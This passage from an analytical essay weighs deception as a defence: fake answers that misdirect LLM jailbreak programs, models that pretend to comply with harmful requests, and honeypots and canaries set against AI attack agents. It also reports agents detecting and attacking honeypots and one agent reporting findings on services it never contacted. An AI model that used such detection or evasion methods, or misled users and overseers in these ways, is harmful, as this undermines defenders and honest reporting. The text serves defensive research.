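The defence lets through the same 90 usable jailbreaks in both cases. Misdirection only makes them harder to find.

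Misdirection has the greatest advantage over refusals when the attacker's prompts are very good. If every prompt would work on the unprotected model ($q = 1$), a defence that refuses leaves only harmful replies on the attacker's shortlist. With refusals, each prompt has a 4.5 percent chance of getting past both the defence and the judge, so 100 independent attempts give the attacker a 99 percent chance of at least one success. With misdirection, an attacker who can check five replies has at most a 28 percent chance of success, however many prompts they send.

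The formula assumes that the defence and the judge make their mistakes independently, but two language models will often miss the same things. Soosahabi and Namsani ran simulations with Llama Guard, a model that screens for harmful content, as the defence. With refusals, 100 attempts and one check, the bound was at least 95 percent for each of five other judges. It was 0.1 percent when the attacker also used Llama Guard as the judge, because the judge then missed exactly the replies that the defence had missed. An attacker can avoid this by choosing another judge, but misdirection reduced the bound for the other five to between 4 and 13 percent.

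### Repeated cycles and cheap checks

The bound of 24 percent applies to one cycle. An attacker who checks five candidates in each of ten cycles has a 94 percent chance of finding a working jailbreak, if the cycles are independent and $\eta$ stays the same. With refusals, the chance would be 99 percent after two cycles. On average, an attacker needs about 19 checks to find a real success with misdirection and fewer than three without it. Misdirection therefore makes the attacker do about seven times as much manual work but doesn't prevent a patient attacker from succeeding.

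Real cycles aren't independent, which may help the defender. The program builds its next prompts on those that scored best, so fake successes can misdirect the whole search. Soosahabi and Namsani expect this effect but leave it out of their analysis. But a person who discovers that a reply is fake can remove it before the next cycle and adjust the judge to detect similar ones.

Misdirection doesn't help when the attacker can easily verify every attempt. The attacker then doesn't need the judge, and each prompt in the example works with probability $q\beta_D = 0.01$, whatever the value of $\gamma$. After 100 independent attempts, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of having succeeded at least once, and after 500, more than 99 percent. Soosahabi and Namsani exclude such cases from their model.

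How easily attackers can tell whether an attack has worked depends on what they want. Checking whether instructions for making a toxin would work takes an expert and perhaps a laboratory. But an attacker who uses prompt injection to make an AI agent email a confidential file can see whether the file arrives. Although Soosahabi and Namsani are mainly concerned about agents, all their tests use jailbreaks, where misdirection is most likely to work.

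### Tests against complete attack programs

The method has three steps. It opens with a sentence or two of agreement. It then shuffles the words of the request, adds others, and has a small model expand the result into about 200 words of coherent text on the subject, without usable instructions. Finally, it adds a question to the user. Judges gave noticeably lower scores to the same kind of reply without the question. Asking a model with its safeguards removed to write misleading answers worked less well and was risky, since it sometimes wrote genuinely harmful ones.

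On 500 forbidden requests, these replies fooled six judges at rates of 43 to 98 percent, so the example's value of 70 percent is realistic. Soosahabi and Namsani then ran three attack programs with 50 goals each against two models, one of which had its safeguards removed. When Llama Guard flagged a model's reply, the defence sent either a refusal or a misleading reply instead. Two newer models checked which of the other reported successes were real, and a person decided the cases where they disagreed.

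| Attack program and target | Real jailbreaks, with refusals | Real jailbreaks, with misdirection | Runs that ended on a misleading reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz, Vicuna | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 44 |
| GPTFuzz, model without safeguards | 10 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 42 |
| PAIR, Vicuna | 5 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 43 |
| PAIR, model without safeguards | 5 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 47 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Vicuna | 3 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 5 |
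| AutoDAN-Turbo, model without safeguards | 8 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 26 |

With refusals, the programs reported 84 successes, of which 41 were real. With misdirection, they reported 217, of which one was real. The share of reported successes that were real, $\eta$, fell from 49 percent to less than 1 percent, as the analysis predicts.

Real jailbreaks fell partly because the attack programs stop at the first apparent success. Of the 50 attempts allowed per goal, GPTFuzz made 34 to 38 on average against refusals, but only six or seven against misdirection. An attacker who noticed the fake answer could restart the program with most of the attempts left.

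The AutoDAN-Turbo results are better evidence that misdirection damages the search itself. Its runs were only 8 percent shorter with misdirection, but its real jailbreaks fell from 11 to none. AutoDAN-Turbo learns from the judge's scores, so fake successes probably distorted what it learned.

### Fake answers on top of other defences

In Zhao and colleagues' system, ProAct, a monitoring model detects when the target refuses a request and passes the topic, in five words at most, to a second model that writes a fake answer. The second model is not given the full request, which makes it less likely to produce something harmful. A third model stands in for the attacker's judge and explains what is unconvincing about each draft, until one convinces it or the attempts run out. Many of the fakes are strings of emoji or code that supposedly contain the instructions, with a note on how to decode them.

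ProAct lowered the attackers' success rate in nearly every combination of four attack programs, six target models and four sets of requests where attacks had succeeded without it. The average fall ranged from 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini, which already resisted many of the attacks, to 61 points for a small Qwen model. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a whole conversation, was the hardest to stop. It still succeeded 52 to 78 percent of the time against the small Qwen model, compared with 97 to 100 percent without ProAct.

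The most useful comparison with refusals comes from a larger test of 3,817 requests to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. X-Teaming succeeded 89 percent of the time against the model alone and 87 percent when a filter refused requests it flagged as malicious. Adding ProAct, which gives fake answers, reduced the success rate to 30 percent. In the main test, which used a sample of 100 requests from the same collection, the rate with ProAct was 11 percent, so other results based on small samples may also be too favourable.

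Zhao and colleagues also combined ProAct with existing defences for GPT-4.1-mini. An output filter alone reduced X-Teaming's success rate to 8–26 percent, and adding fake answers reduced it to 0–2 percent. Fake answers helped much less against DAGR, a program that attacks with single prompts, lowering its success rate from 44–49 percent to 30–41 percent. DAGR's judge seems harder to fool. On one set of requests, fake answers accounted for 29–56 percent of the successful defences against DAGR, depending on the target, and 79–95 percent of those against X-Teaming.

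All these success rates rely on the attack programs' own reports. In Soosahabi and Namsani's tests, about half of the successes reported against refusals were false, so the true rates are probably lower both with and without ProAct.

### Attacks that build up over a conversation

In *HoneyTrap*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested misdirection on conversations that start innocently. In one, the attacker begins with the importance of transparency in government and works towards an article falsely claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. HoneyTrap divides the defence among four instances of a language model. One stalls with vague replies, another gives the attacker a false impression of progress, a third coordinates the replies, and the fourth writes a report on the attack.

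Li and colleagues compared HoneyTrap with four defences that add safety instructions or specially tuned text to the prompt, to make the model better at resisting. They used 100 attack conversations of three to ten turns. Adding up the results for the seven types of attack gives these totals:

| Target model | Successful attacks with HoneyTrap | With the best of the other four defences |
|---|---|---|
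| GPT-3.5-turbo | 6 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| GPT-4 | 6 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 of 100 | 23 of 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

HoneyTrap did clearly better on Gemini and probably on Llama, but the differences on the two GPT models could easily be due to chance. *HoneyTrap* reports averages that make the GPT gaps look wider, at about 6 percent against 11 or 12, but these averages don't match the paper's own results by type of attack.

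HoneyTrap also gave at least one misleading reply in 53 to 67 percent of the conversations. Li and colleagues call this percentage the "mislead success rate". A judge model decided which replies were misleading. But the attacks came from a prepared set of conversations, so there was no attacker to believe the replies or give up. The experiment shows that HoneyTrap releases less harmful text than some other defences, but it doesn't show whether HoneyTrap diverts attackers.

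### Training a model to fail harmlessly

ProAct and HoneyTrap add other models around the target. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) changed the target itself, so that it would tend to give useless answers when its safeguards fail. They observe that a jailbroken model usually gives correct, usable instructions.

Simko and colleagues wrote 5,000 "honeypots", answers that sound harmful but are useless. One, for a request about sending hate mail to a public figure, recommends using invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays and putting the wrong city on the envelope. Four automated judges rated it harmful, but a human reader did not. The researchers added the honeypots to circuit breaking, a form of robust training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful text. The training discourages both honeypots and truly harmful answers,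 so the model should still refuse. If the model doesn't refuse, an extra term in the training objective makes the honeypot somewhat more likely than the harmful answer.

Compared with robust training alone, successful attacks on the model Qwen3 8B fell slightly, according to the conference slides. The change in the attacks that still succeeded may matter more, since human raters found the resulting answers less usable and often nonsensical. *Training with Honeypots* reports fewer successful attacks and less usable answers on average across several models, attacks and judges, with no loss on normal tasks.

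This method both hardens the model and deceives the attacker. In the formula, it lowers $q$, the share of prompts that get a truly harmful reply, while misdirection leaves $q$ unchanged and only hides the successes. It therefore also helps against an attacker who can check every attempt. It also does not need to detect an attack while the model is in use.

*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan and colleagues, final version 2020) had earlier used training to plant false targets, called trapdoors. Each trapdoor is a secret pattern that makes an image classifier misclassify any image containing it, and the defender rejects images that the network processes too much like images with the pattern. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020) applied the idea to text classifiers. It plants phrases such as "queen gambit" that change the classifier's output, so an attacker searching for words with this effect finds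 the planted ones first.

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, needed two and a half hours to defeat the basic version of the image defence. He searched for images that fooled the classifier without resembling the pattern. The detector caught none of them, even at a setting where it wrongly flagged 10 percent of ordinary images. An attacker who didn't know the pattern's effect on the network could estimate it by running ordinary attacks and averaging the results. Shan and colleagues then added randomness and further checks, which Carlini did not try to break. His method required access to the network's internals, but the weakness is more general, because an attacker may be able to learn whatever common feature lets the defender recognise planted flaws.

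### Dependence on detection

Unlike the training method, misdirection can mislead an attacker only when the defence has noticed something. The earlier example shows how much depends on the miss rate, with everything else unchanged:

| Harmful replies that the defence misses | Chance of success in one cycle, with refusals | With misdirection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 5% |
| 5% | 90% | 24% |
| 20% | Over 99% | 68% |
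| 50% | Over 99% | 96% |

Misdirection adds little to a defence that misses half of all harmful replies. It is very valuable at a miss rate of 5 percent, because a defender who kept using refusals would have to cut the miss rate to about 0.5 percent to get the same bound. That tenfold reduction would be hard for any filter to achieve, but it would also reduce successes tenfold for an attacker who can verify every attempt, against whom misdirection achieves nothing.

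Zhao and colleagues argue that misdirection makes detection less demanding in long attacks, because a defence may need to catch the attack only once if the attacker then believes the fake answer and stops. A defence that refuses has to catch the attack at every turn. The first, clumsy attempts are also the easiest to catch. This is plausible for programs like PAIR but not for attacks designed to start innocently. In a three-turn example from *HoneyTrap*, the estimated probability of malice was 9 percent at the first turn, 34 percent at the second and 55 percent at the third. A defender who waits for near certainty would not have acted by the third turn, and one who acts at 34 percent will mislead many people who are just discussing politics.

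### False answers to innocent users

A defence that gives misleading answers whenever it would have refused affects the same innocent users as refusing would, but does them more harm. Users who are refused know it and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, whereas those given a convincing false answer may act on it, which could be dangerous if the question was about chemicals or medicines.

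Most of those who get false answers may be innocent, because attacks are rare. If 100 out of a million requests were hostile, a defence that caught 95 percent of them and had the same false-alarm rate as Anthropic's improved classifiers, 0.05 percent, would mislead 95 attackers and 500 innocent users. The innocent users would receive 84 percent of the false answers.

The published checks on ordinary use don't address this problem. ProAct didn't change scores on an instruction-following test, but it acts only after a refusal, and models rarely refuse the harmless tasks in such a test. The concern is for users whose legitimate questions sound dangerous. Soosahabi and Namsani acknowledge that they did not study the effects on innocent people. They think misdirection may suit systems where only software agents talk to each other, and that chatbots may still need clear refusals.

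A defender can reduce the harm to innocent users by giving false answers only after an account has been flagged several times. In the example, about one in five of the attacker's prompts triggers a flag, so the attacker would reach three flags after about 15 attempts and gain little from the refusals before that. Most ordinary users would never reach three, though a toxicologist might. The harm also depends on what the false answers contain. A vague text or an undecodable string of emoji wastes an innocent person's time, while a wrong recipe with plausible quantities could injure somebody.

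By the third flag, the company could also suspend the account. None of the tests of misdirection compared it with suspension, which involves no false answers. Misdirection is better than suspension only if the attacker can easily open new accounts and doesn't realise the answers are fake.

### Honesty

The other main objection is that a model that learns to mislead attackers may become less honest with everyone else. Some models already mislead without special training. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues gave more than 80 models harmful requests and an explicit choice between refusing, complying and pretending to comply. Many chose to pretend, including recent Gemini models, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. When told to pretend, more capable models did so more convincingly.

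Panfilov and colleagues also tested faking as a defence by instructing Qwen3-32B to fake harmful answers. They attacked the model with a program that uses the model's internals to adjust the prompt. The attack soon produced replies that a standard judge scored as harmful, but a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, classified 96 percent of them as fake. When the model had ordinary safety instructions instead, the probe classified the extracted answers as honest, meaning they were genuinely harmful.

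They still advise developers not to encourage the behaviour, because it could spread to situations where nobody wants it, and because it might only hide weaknesses temporarily and give developers a false sense of security. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Covert Deception Attacks* gives some support to the first concern. It reports that training models to deceive users on chosen topics undermines their honesty and harmlessness while they still seem trustworthy. That training aimed to deceive ordinary users, so it may do more damage than training models to give useless answers to harmful requests.

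Panfilov and colleagues, however, found no relationship between how often a model faked harmful answers and how often it lied in a general test of honesty. But they compared existing models, so their result doesn't show how training a particular model to fake harmful answers would affect its honesty. *Training with Honeypots* reports unchanged performance on normal tasks, which is reassuring but doesn't measure honesty. A developer who uses the method should test honesty separately.

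The objection is weaker for ProAct and for Soosahabi and Namsani's method, because a separate model writes the false answers and the main model's training stays the same. The company still deceives some users, but it doesn't risk teaching its main model to deceive them, and it can switch the false answers off.

Fake answers also interfere with the developer's own safety tests. All the judges that Panfilov and colleagues tried accepted fakes as real, so a developer who relies on such judges could conclude that a safe model is dangerous, or overlook a few real jailbreaks among many fake ones. If a separate model writes the fakes, the developer can label them in the logs. If the main model writes them, the developer needs something like the probe, which flagged more than 99 percent of fakes and fewer than 5 percent of ordinary answers in three large models but was unreliable in smaller ones.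 Outside attackers can also use such a probe if they can download the model's weights, but not if the model is available only as an online service.

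## What happens when the attacker expects traps

Attackers can read the research on deception too. Anyone can study the code of the best-known honeypots, Tracebit publishes the texts it plants, and a criminal can warn an agent about decoys with one sentence in a prompt. The fifth premise is that deception still works against an attacker who has prepared in these ways.

### A public method and a secret location

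In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers apply this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, to much more than ciphers, and it leads to an obvious objection to decoys. If a defence works only while attackers don't know about it, it will fail as soon as they find out.

The usual reply is that decoys also have a key, which is their location. Many organisations prefer not to reveal that they use decoys, but a company could announce that some of its passwords are canaries and lose little protection, as long as nobody could tell which ones. Honeywords work this way, because the only secret is which of the 20 passwords stored for each account is real.

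That secret is tiny by cryptographic standards. One position out of 20 amounts to about 4.3 bits of information ($\log_2 20$), while modern encryption keys have at least 128. It is enough because a thief who tries a honeyword sets off an alarm, whereas someone guessing an encryption key can try billions of values unnoticed. Similarly, a four-digit bank PIN is reasonably safe because the card stops working after a few wrong tries.

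However, a decoy, unlike an encryption key, has to be somewhere attackers can examine it and look for differences from the real thing. A decoy therefore satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle only if an attacker who has its software, but no list of where it runs, can't pick it out without setting off the alarm.

### Warning people

The Tularosa study tested whether decoys work on people who expect them. More than 130 professional penetration testers each spent a day attacking a copy of the same simulated company network, which had 50 real machines. For some of them the network also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as the real machines did but on which every attack failed. Separately, the researchers told some of the testers that there might be deception on the network. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological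 Cyber Deception*, analysed the results of 123 testers in four groups:

| | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 35 testers | 28 testers |
| 50 decoys | 30 testers | 30 testers |

The testers who faced decoys and had been told about them differed most from those who had neither decoys nor a warning. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the warning reduced testers' progress and increased their effort, even when they could not reliably identify the decoys.

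Earlier research was mixed. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues cite a survey that concluded deception works significantly better when attackers don't know about it, and a theoretical paper that argued attackers who know about it will suspect traps everywhere, even in harmless oddities. The Tularosa study supports the second view, at least for decoys as good as the ones it used.

The design helped the decoys in two ways. First, a failed attack didn't give a decoy away, because attacks on real machines often fail too, due to a faulty exploit or a protective program. Second, half the machines in the network were decoys, a far higher share than most companies would install.

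### Warning AI agents

In June 2026 Tracebit published a similar experiment in which ten AI models attacked a live cloud account. Announcing it, the company called AI attackers an existential threat to a business like its own. The agents gained administrator access in some of the 951 runs. In 95.9 percent of those, according to *Webinar* (Brucato, 2026), a canary had raised the alarm before the attack succeeded.

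Tracebit reports that warning an agent that deception might be present lowered the rate of full compromise from 20 to 3 percent. This comparison covers 599 scored runs with ten models under four conditions. Even if each of the two groups had only 150 runs, chance would almost never produce such a gap. In Tracebit's next study, full compromise meant administrator access plus a lasting way back in.

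Datadog Security Labs' *Autonomous offensive security agents, impactful application flaws, and fwd:cloudsec videos* notes that agents warned about traps still set off canaries. So the warning made the agents less successful but not good at avoiding canaries.

This seems to conflict with Horizon3's questionnaire, where models attacked most of the traps they had recognised. Claude Opus 4.7, which was in both tests, marked 77 percent of the decoys in the questionnaire, yet its success fell sharply when Tracebit warned it, according to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026). Horizon3 acknowledges the conflict and leaves open whether the test environment, the prompt or the kind of deception explains it.

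Much of the conflict arises because the studies counted different things. The questionnaire measured contact with traps, while Tracebit's figures of 20 and 3 percent measure completed attacks. A warned agent can touch many traps and still complete fewer attacks. The questionnaire also can't show what a warning changes, because it gave every model the option of marking a line as a trap and so had no unwarned group.

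A little hesitation at each step also adds up over a long attack. Suppose that full compromise takes six steps, and that a warned agent suspects a trap at every one but goes ahead 73.4 percent as often as an unwarned agent would. That figure is the rate at which models in the questionnaire attacked traps they had named. This multiplies the chance of completing all six steps by $0.734^6$, or about 0.16, which would lower a success rate of 20 percent to 3 percent. The number of steps is invented, and the close match is partly luck. Even so, an agent that ignores most of its suspicions can still fail at most of the attacks it would otherwise have completed.

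The consequences of getting caught probably matter too. Marking a trap in the questionnaire had no consequences. In its July study, Tracebit told the agents to be stealthy where possible. If the June prompts were similar, a warned agent had a reason to avoid conspicuous steps such as making itself an administrator. Reading one more secret looks harmless by comparison, which would explain why warned agents kept touching canaries but rarely completed the attack.

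It is less clear how a defender could use this. Cox, in Tracebit's July announcement, points out that defenders don't write the prompts that attackers give their agents. An attacker who knows about the result can leave out the warning. The agent will then trigger canaries without suspecting them, but an attacker who expects to finish before anyone responds may accept that.

A defender can still make an agent suspicious through what it finds on the defender's systems. According to Tracebit, OpenAI recommended this at the Black Hat security conference after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. An agent that finds a credential should be unsure whether using it will work or trigger an investigation, and in OpenAI's words, "Uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker." However, a notice on the defender's systems may influence a model less than its operator's prompt does, because developers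 train models to distrust text from outside.

### Knowing what to look for

A vague warning makes an agent doubt everything. An attacker would benefit more from knowing how to tell decoys from real systems. Rouxii (Cordeiro et al., September 2026) measures how much specific knowledge helps an attacker do this. In Rouxii, a language model chooses from a set of ready-made probes, reads the results, and judges whether each service is real or a honeypot.

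The researchers ran two versions of the agent with the same models, tools and targets, changing only the prompt. The second version marked known signs of honeypots in the probe results and gave the model a rule for interpreting them. They tested three open-weight models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on 11 arrangements of real and fake services, repeating each 12 times. Together with two existing attack agents used for comparison, this produced 1,544 reports.

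The guidance raised the share of honeypots that the models identified from 19 to 97 percent, and two of the three models then missed none. The average without guidance hides large differences between the honeypots:

| Honeypot | What it imitates | Identified without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowrie | Remote login to a server | 68% | 98% |
| Conpot | An industrial controller's web page | 38% | Over 99% |
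| Conpot | A controller that uses the Modbus protocol | 0% | 90% |
| Conpot | A controller that uses the S7 protocol | 2% | Over 99% |
| GasPot | A fuel tank gauge | 2% | 99% |

Cowrie's 68 percent is a bad sign for anyone who relies on a popular honeypot, because nobody had told these agents what to look for. One model, Gemma 4, identified Cowrie as a honeypot all 48 times. It also judged the real login service correctly all 48 times, so it wasn't just calling every login service a honeypot. Cordeiro and colleagues attribute the better results on ordinary computer services to training data, which covers them much more than industrial equipment.

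The 97 percent result is limited evidence that the models can detect decoys, because the guidance described the same honeypots that the researchers had installed. The models were applying a list, and the study doesn't show that they could recognise a decoy nobody had described before.

With guidance, the models mistook the real service for a honeypot in 1 of 142 verdicts, or 0.7 percent, compared with 7 of 142 without guidance. So the guided models didn't achieve their high detection rate by suspecting everything. But 1 mistake in 142 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4 percent, and the only kind of real service tested was a remote login. An old, badly configured real server might look much more like a honeypot. The tests included no real industrial equipment, so the false alarm rate for it is unknown.

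One of the comparison agents, PentestGPT, gave no usable verdict on 626 of the 1,008 honeypots it faced. It often approached the industrial ones with general-purpose tools and waited for a reply that never came. In 115 cases, it reported findings about a service it had never really contacted. Cordeiro and colleagues count these stalls as a success for the honeypots, which seems generous because a real controller would probably ignore the same tools.

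### Common honeypots and bespoke decoys

Anyone can install Cowrie, including an attacker who wants to study it. A sign that gives one copy away, such as a login that accepts nonsense names and passwords, also gives away every other copy with the same settings. An attacker who finds one sign can therefore check thousands of potential targets for it. An internet-wide study that Cordeiro and colleagues cite identified 7,605 honeypots of nine kinds, including 1,938 copies of Cowrie, by sending each a single packet. Once a paper describes such a sign, the description can also enter the training data of the next generation of models.

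Developers can remove a sign that reveals a honeypot after someone publishes it, but this helps only the defenders who update. In the same study, 27 percent of the honeypots had not been updated in the previous 31 months.

A decoy made for one organisation avoids this problem because an attacker has no other copy to compare it with and little reason to spend weeks learning to spot one that only a single target uses. Such a decoy can also use the organisation's own naming habits and software. The shadow copy in the Gingerbread experiments takes this furthest by running the real application.

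Bespoke decoys can still stand out. Tracebit warns that an AI attacker can compare huge numbers of resources and notice a canary that doesn't match the rest, or one that nobody has used for six months. A person would rarely check the dates on hundreds of stored passwords, but an agent can do it with a short command. Knossos, a decoy cloud environment described in the newsletter tl;dr sec, sends itself realistic traffic so that it looks used.

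A canary credential has fewer features to get wrong than a fake server. If the same cloud provider issues the real and fake keys, they can have the same format and behave the same way until somebody uses them. However, their origin can still reveal which keys are fake. Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked keys, has shown that an attacker could recognise some widely used free canary keys without using them, because so many came from the same few accounts. Like Cowrie honeypots, those canaries had a common maker, a weakness that a company avoids by issuing its own.

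### When the honeypot is the target

A honeypot has to process whatever an attacker sends it, so it can have security flaws like any other program. Cordeiro and colleagues examined the code of the three honeypots in their experiment and found problems in each. An attacker could stop Conpot from answering while simple monitoring still showed it as running, and its log did not record the cause. In GasPot, an attacker could change the data that the fake gauge reports, which corrupts any intelligence the defender later draws from it.

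The third problem weakened a filter meant to stop intruders from using Cowrie to reach internal addresses. A separate error blocked the connection, so the attack only froze the session. Cowrie's developers have since fixed the code, but every release up to the one tested remains affected. GasPot's weakness is partly deliberate, because the old devices it imitates had no protection either.

The experiment also gave Rouxii the means to carry out these attacks. When guided agents had identified a honeypot and had to decide whether to attack it, they did so in 655 of 663 cases. Agents without guidance did so in 140 of 195. An agent can therefore attack a honeypot even after recognising it. However, the prompts described the work as an authorised test and supplied the attack, so these rates don't show what a criminal's agent would do on its own initiative.

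A defender can limit the damage by sending the alarm to a separate system at first contact, before the attacker can interfere with the honeypot. It also helps to check regularly that the honeypot gives sensible answers, not just that it accepts connections. Canary credentials largely avoid this problem because a fake key is only text, with no program for an attacker to break.

### A game of decoys and deterrence

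A simple game shows how much recognition is worth to an attacker. Suppose a share $p$ of all targets are decoys. The attacker gains $V$ from hitting a real target and loses $C$ when a decoy leads to capture. As with a suspected trap in the questionnaire, an attack on a randomly chosen target pays only if

$$p < \frac{V}{V+C}.$$

With $V = 10$ and $C = 40$, the limit is 0.2. If one target in five is a decoy and the attacker can't tell which, the expected gain from an attack is zero. This kind of deterrence still works when the attacker knows all of these numbers, so it satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle.

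Now suppose that the attacker recognises a share $r$ of the decoys, wrongly suspects a share $f$ of the real systems, and attacks only what looks real. The chance that such a target is a decoy after all is

$$p' = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Rouxii's two recognition rates give very different results when $p = 0.2$ and $f$ stays at 0.7 percent:

| Attacker | Chance that a target judged real is a decoy | Average gain per attack | Decoys needed per 100 real systems to make attacks unprofitable |
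|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises no decoys | 20% | 0 | 25 |
| Recognises 19% | 17% | 1.5 | 31 |
| Recognises 97% | 0.75% | 9.6 | 828 |

An agent that recognises 19 percent of decoys is only slightly better off than one that recognises none, and the defender can offset that advantage by adding six decoys. Against an agent that recognises 97 percent, the defender would need more than eight decoys for every real system. Redesigning the decoys so that the known signs no longer apply would make much more sense than adding copies of the old ones.

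Deterrence also depends on $C$, which may be low for an AI attacker. A human intruder may fear prison, but an operator who loses one agent might lose only an account and a rented server. If $C$ is 1 instead of 40, attacking is worthwhile as long as fewer than 91 percent of targets are decoys, even for an agent that recognises none of them.

An agent that recognises decoys is also less likely to set off the alarm. If it attacks 20 targets it has judged real, its chance of hitting at least one decoy falls from about 98 percent when it recognises 19 percent of decoys to 14 percent when it recognises 97 percent.

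These figures depend on the agent being able to judge a target without touching it, which Rouxii's agents couldn't do. They tried to log in and sent test messages before deciding whether a target was a honeypot. Inside a company network, where nobody has a reason to contact a honeypot, those probes would already have alerted the defender to the intrusion. Recognising the honeypot after that would only save the attacker time and keep the defender from learning more.

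An attacker checking for traps has the advantage on the open internet, because automated scanners contact every machine all day and a defender can't treat each contact as an intrusion. A canary credential is harder to check safely, both there and inside the defender's network, because the only sure test is to use it, which alerts the defender.

### Real systems that look fake

An attacker who skips everything suspicious avoids traps but also gives up some real targets. The loss is small at a false-alarm rate of 0.7 percent. But the two comparison agents in the Rouxii study called the real login service a honeypot in about 19 percent of their verdicts, so they would lose almost a fifth of their opportunities under the same policy.

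Warnings increase this kind of avoidance. After each scan, Cordeiro and colleagues asked the agents for their next step, first without mentioning honeypots and then after telling them that some were present. After the warning, the agents withdrew from 23 percent of the targets they had planned to attack if they had no guidance on recognising honeypots, and from 40 percent if they did. These targets included both real services and honeypots.

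A defender might therefore benefit from making real systems look fake. Neil Rowe and colleagues proposed such "fake honeypots" in 2007, with human attackers in mind. The strongest evidence with AI agents comes from Tracebit, whose fake security report kept four models from reaching an objective in nearly every run, although those agents didn't know that defenders use this tactic.

The game suggests that the disguise can work even on an attacker who knows about it, provided there are enough real decoys. Suppose there are 100 real systems and 25 decoys, the attacker can recognise 24 of the decoys, and the defender gives 80 of the real systems the same signs as those 24. The attacker then faces 104 suspicious targets, of which 23 percent are decoys. That is above the limit of 20 percent, so attacking them isn't worthwhile. If all 100 real systems carry the signs, the share falls to 19 percent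 and attacks become worthwhile again.

Each recognised decoy can protect up to $C/V$ real systems, which is four with these numbers. With $C = 1$, all 24 decoys would protect only two real systems. The disguise is therefore another defence that fails against an attacker with little to lose from getting caught, whereas a patch would stop that attacker too.

A real system that looks like a honeypot could attract agents like Rouxii's, which attacked most of the honeypots they recognised. The resemblance could also hide it from people trying to help its owner. Censys left probable honeypots out of its count of exposed PHP services, so any warning based on that count would have missed a real server mistaken for one.

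## What deception costs, and how to divide effort between decoys and repair

Someone has to create every decoy, keep it convincing and respond to its alarms. The sixth premise of the case for planting weaknesses is that this work costs less than getting the same benefit from repair. The experiments with AI attackers give little evidence on this. Ghifiardi compared a canary with a closed leak but did not compare their costs, and most of the other studies left the real weakness open. The best evidence comes from organisations that have tried decoys or advise others on them.

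### The British trials

In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on a year of testing deception as a defence. The work involved 121 organisations, 14 commercial suppliers and 10 product trials in settings from cloud services to industrial equipment, according to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics*. Most of the organisations thought deception could be valuable, especially for detecting new kinds of attack. But measures of outcomes were scarce, so we can't tell from the trials how many break-ins the decoys exposed, or whether the same effort spent on repair would have prevented more.

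The trials are more informative about what goes wrong. The NCSC warned that badly configured tools may "fail to detect threats or lead to a false sense of security" and can give attackers a way in. Organisations without a clear strategy risked getting noise instead of useful alerts. Many didn't know where to start, and suppliers' inconsistent vocabulary made their products hard to compare.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that 90 percent of the organisations preferred not to advertise their decoys. The NCSC thinks they may be missing an opportunity, because some research suggests that attackers who know about decoys become less confident. Much of that research is about people. Ferguson-Walter (2022) summarises a series of experiments on experienced testers and attributes the effect of decoys to innate human limitations. Tracebit's results suggest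 that a warning can hinder AI agents too, but an agent has to read the warning, and it may never see a company's press release.

The NCSC plans at least 5,000 decoy systems on the British internet, 20,000 inside private networks, 200,000 in cloud services and two million honeytokens. Honeytokens probably outnumber decoy systems largely because they cost less, since a honeytoken such as a fake key needs no server.

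### Advice from CISA, OpenAI and Anthropic

The US agency CISA published its first detailed guide to decoys on September 16, 2026. The guide assumes that some intruders will get in, and focuses on those who use valid logins and a system's own administrative tools, whose activity ordinary monitoring can hardly distinguish from normal work. *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026) quotes Chris Butera, the acting head of CISA's cybersecurity division, who calls decoys "very low-cost but actually high-fidelity" and thinks they especially suit sectors short of staff and money.

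The cost of a decoy depends on its type. CISA rates honeytokens as low in complexity and honeypots as medium to high, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks*. CISA's guide covers only decoys inside an organisation's own network. Its examples include an administrator login that nobody should ever use and a fake spreadsheet on a shared drive (Zorz, 2026, *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using*). Organisations can plant and watch these with software they already own, such as the system that manages staff accounts. Luring attackers into a controlled environment to study them takes isolated equipment, good logs and skilled people who can manage the legal risks, so CISA treats it as a later step.

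Planning decoys also takes work. MeriTalk's *CISA Issues Guidance for Deploying Cyber Decoys* summarises CISA's example of a medium-sized water company. The company lists its equipment, reviews its monitoring, and compares what it can detect with the techniques that likely attackers use. It finds gaps in its detection of phishing, misuse of the Windows tool PowerShell, and theft of cloud backups before deciding where to put decoys. The company would have to do much of this work even without decoys, because it needs the same list of equipment to know what to patch.

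OpenAI recommended honeytokens in its Black Hat talk, but Tracebit quotes it as saying that defenders should invest in slowing agents down "as well additionally". According to CounterCraft, another company that sells deception, OpenAI also advised defenders to attack their own systems continuously with AI agents, and to automate every step from finding a flaw to installing the patch and, if necessary, withdrawing it. Automating only discovery would leave human engineers as the bottleneck.

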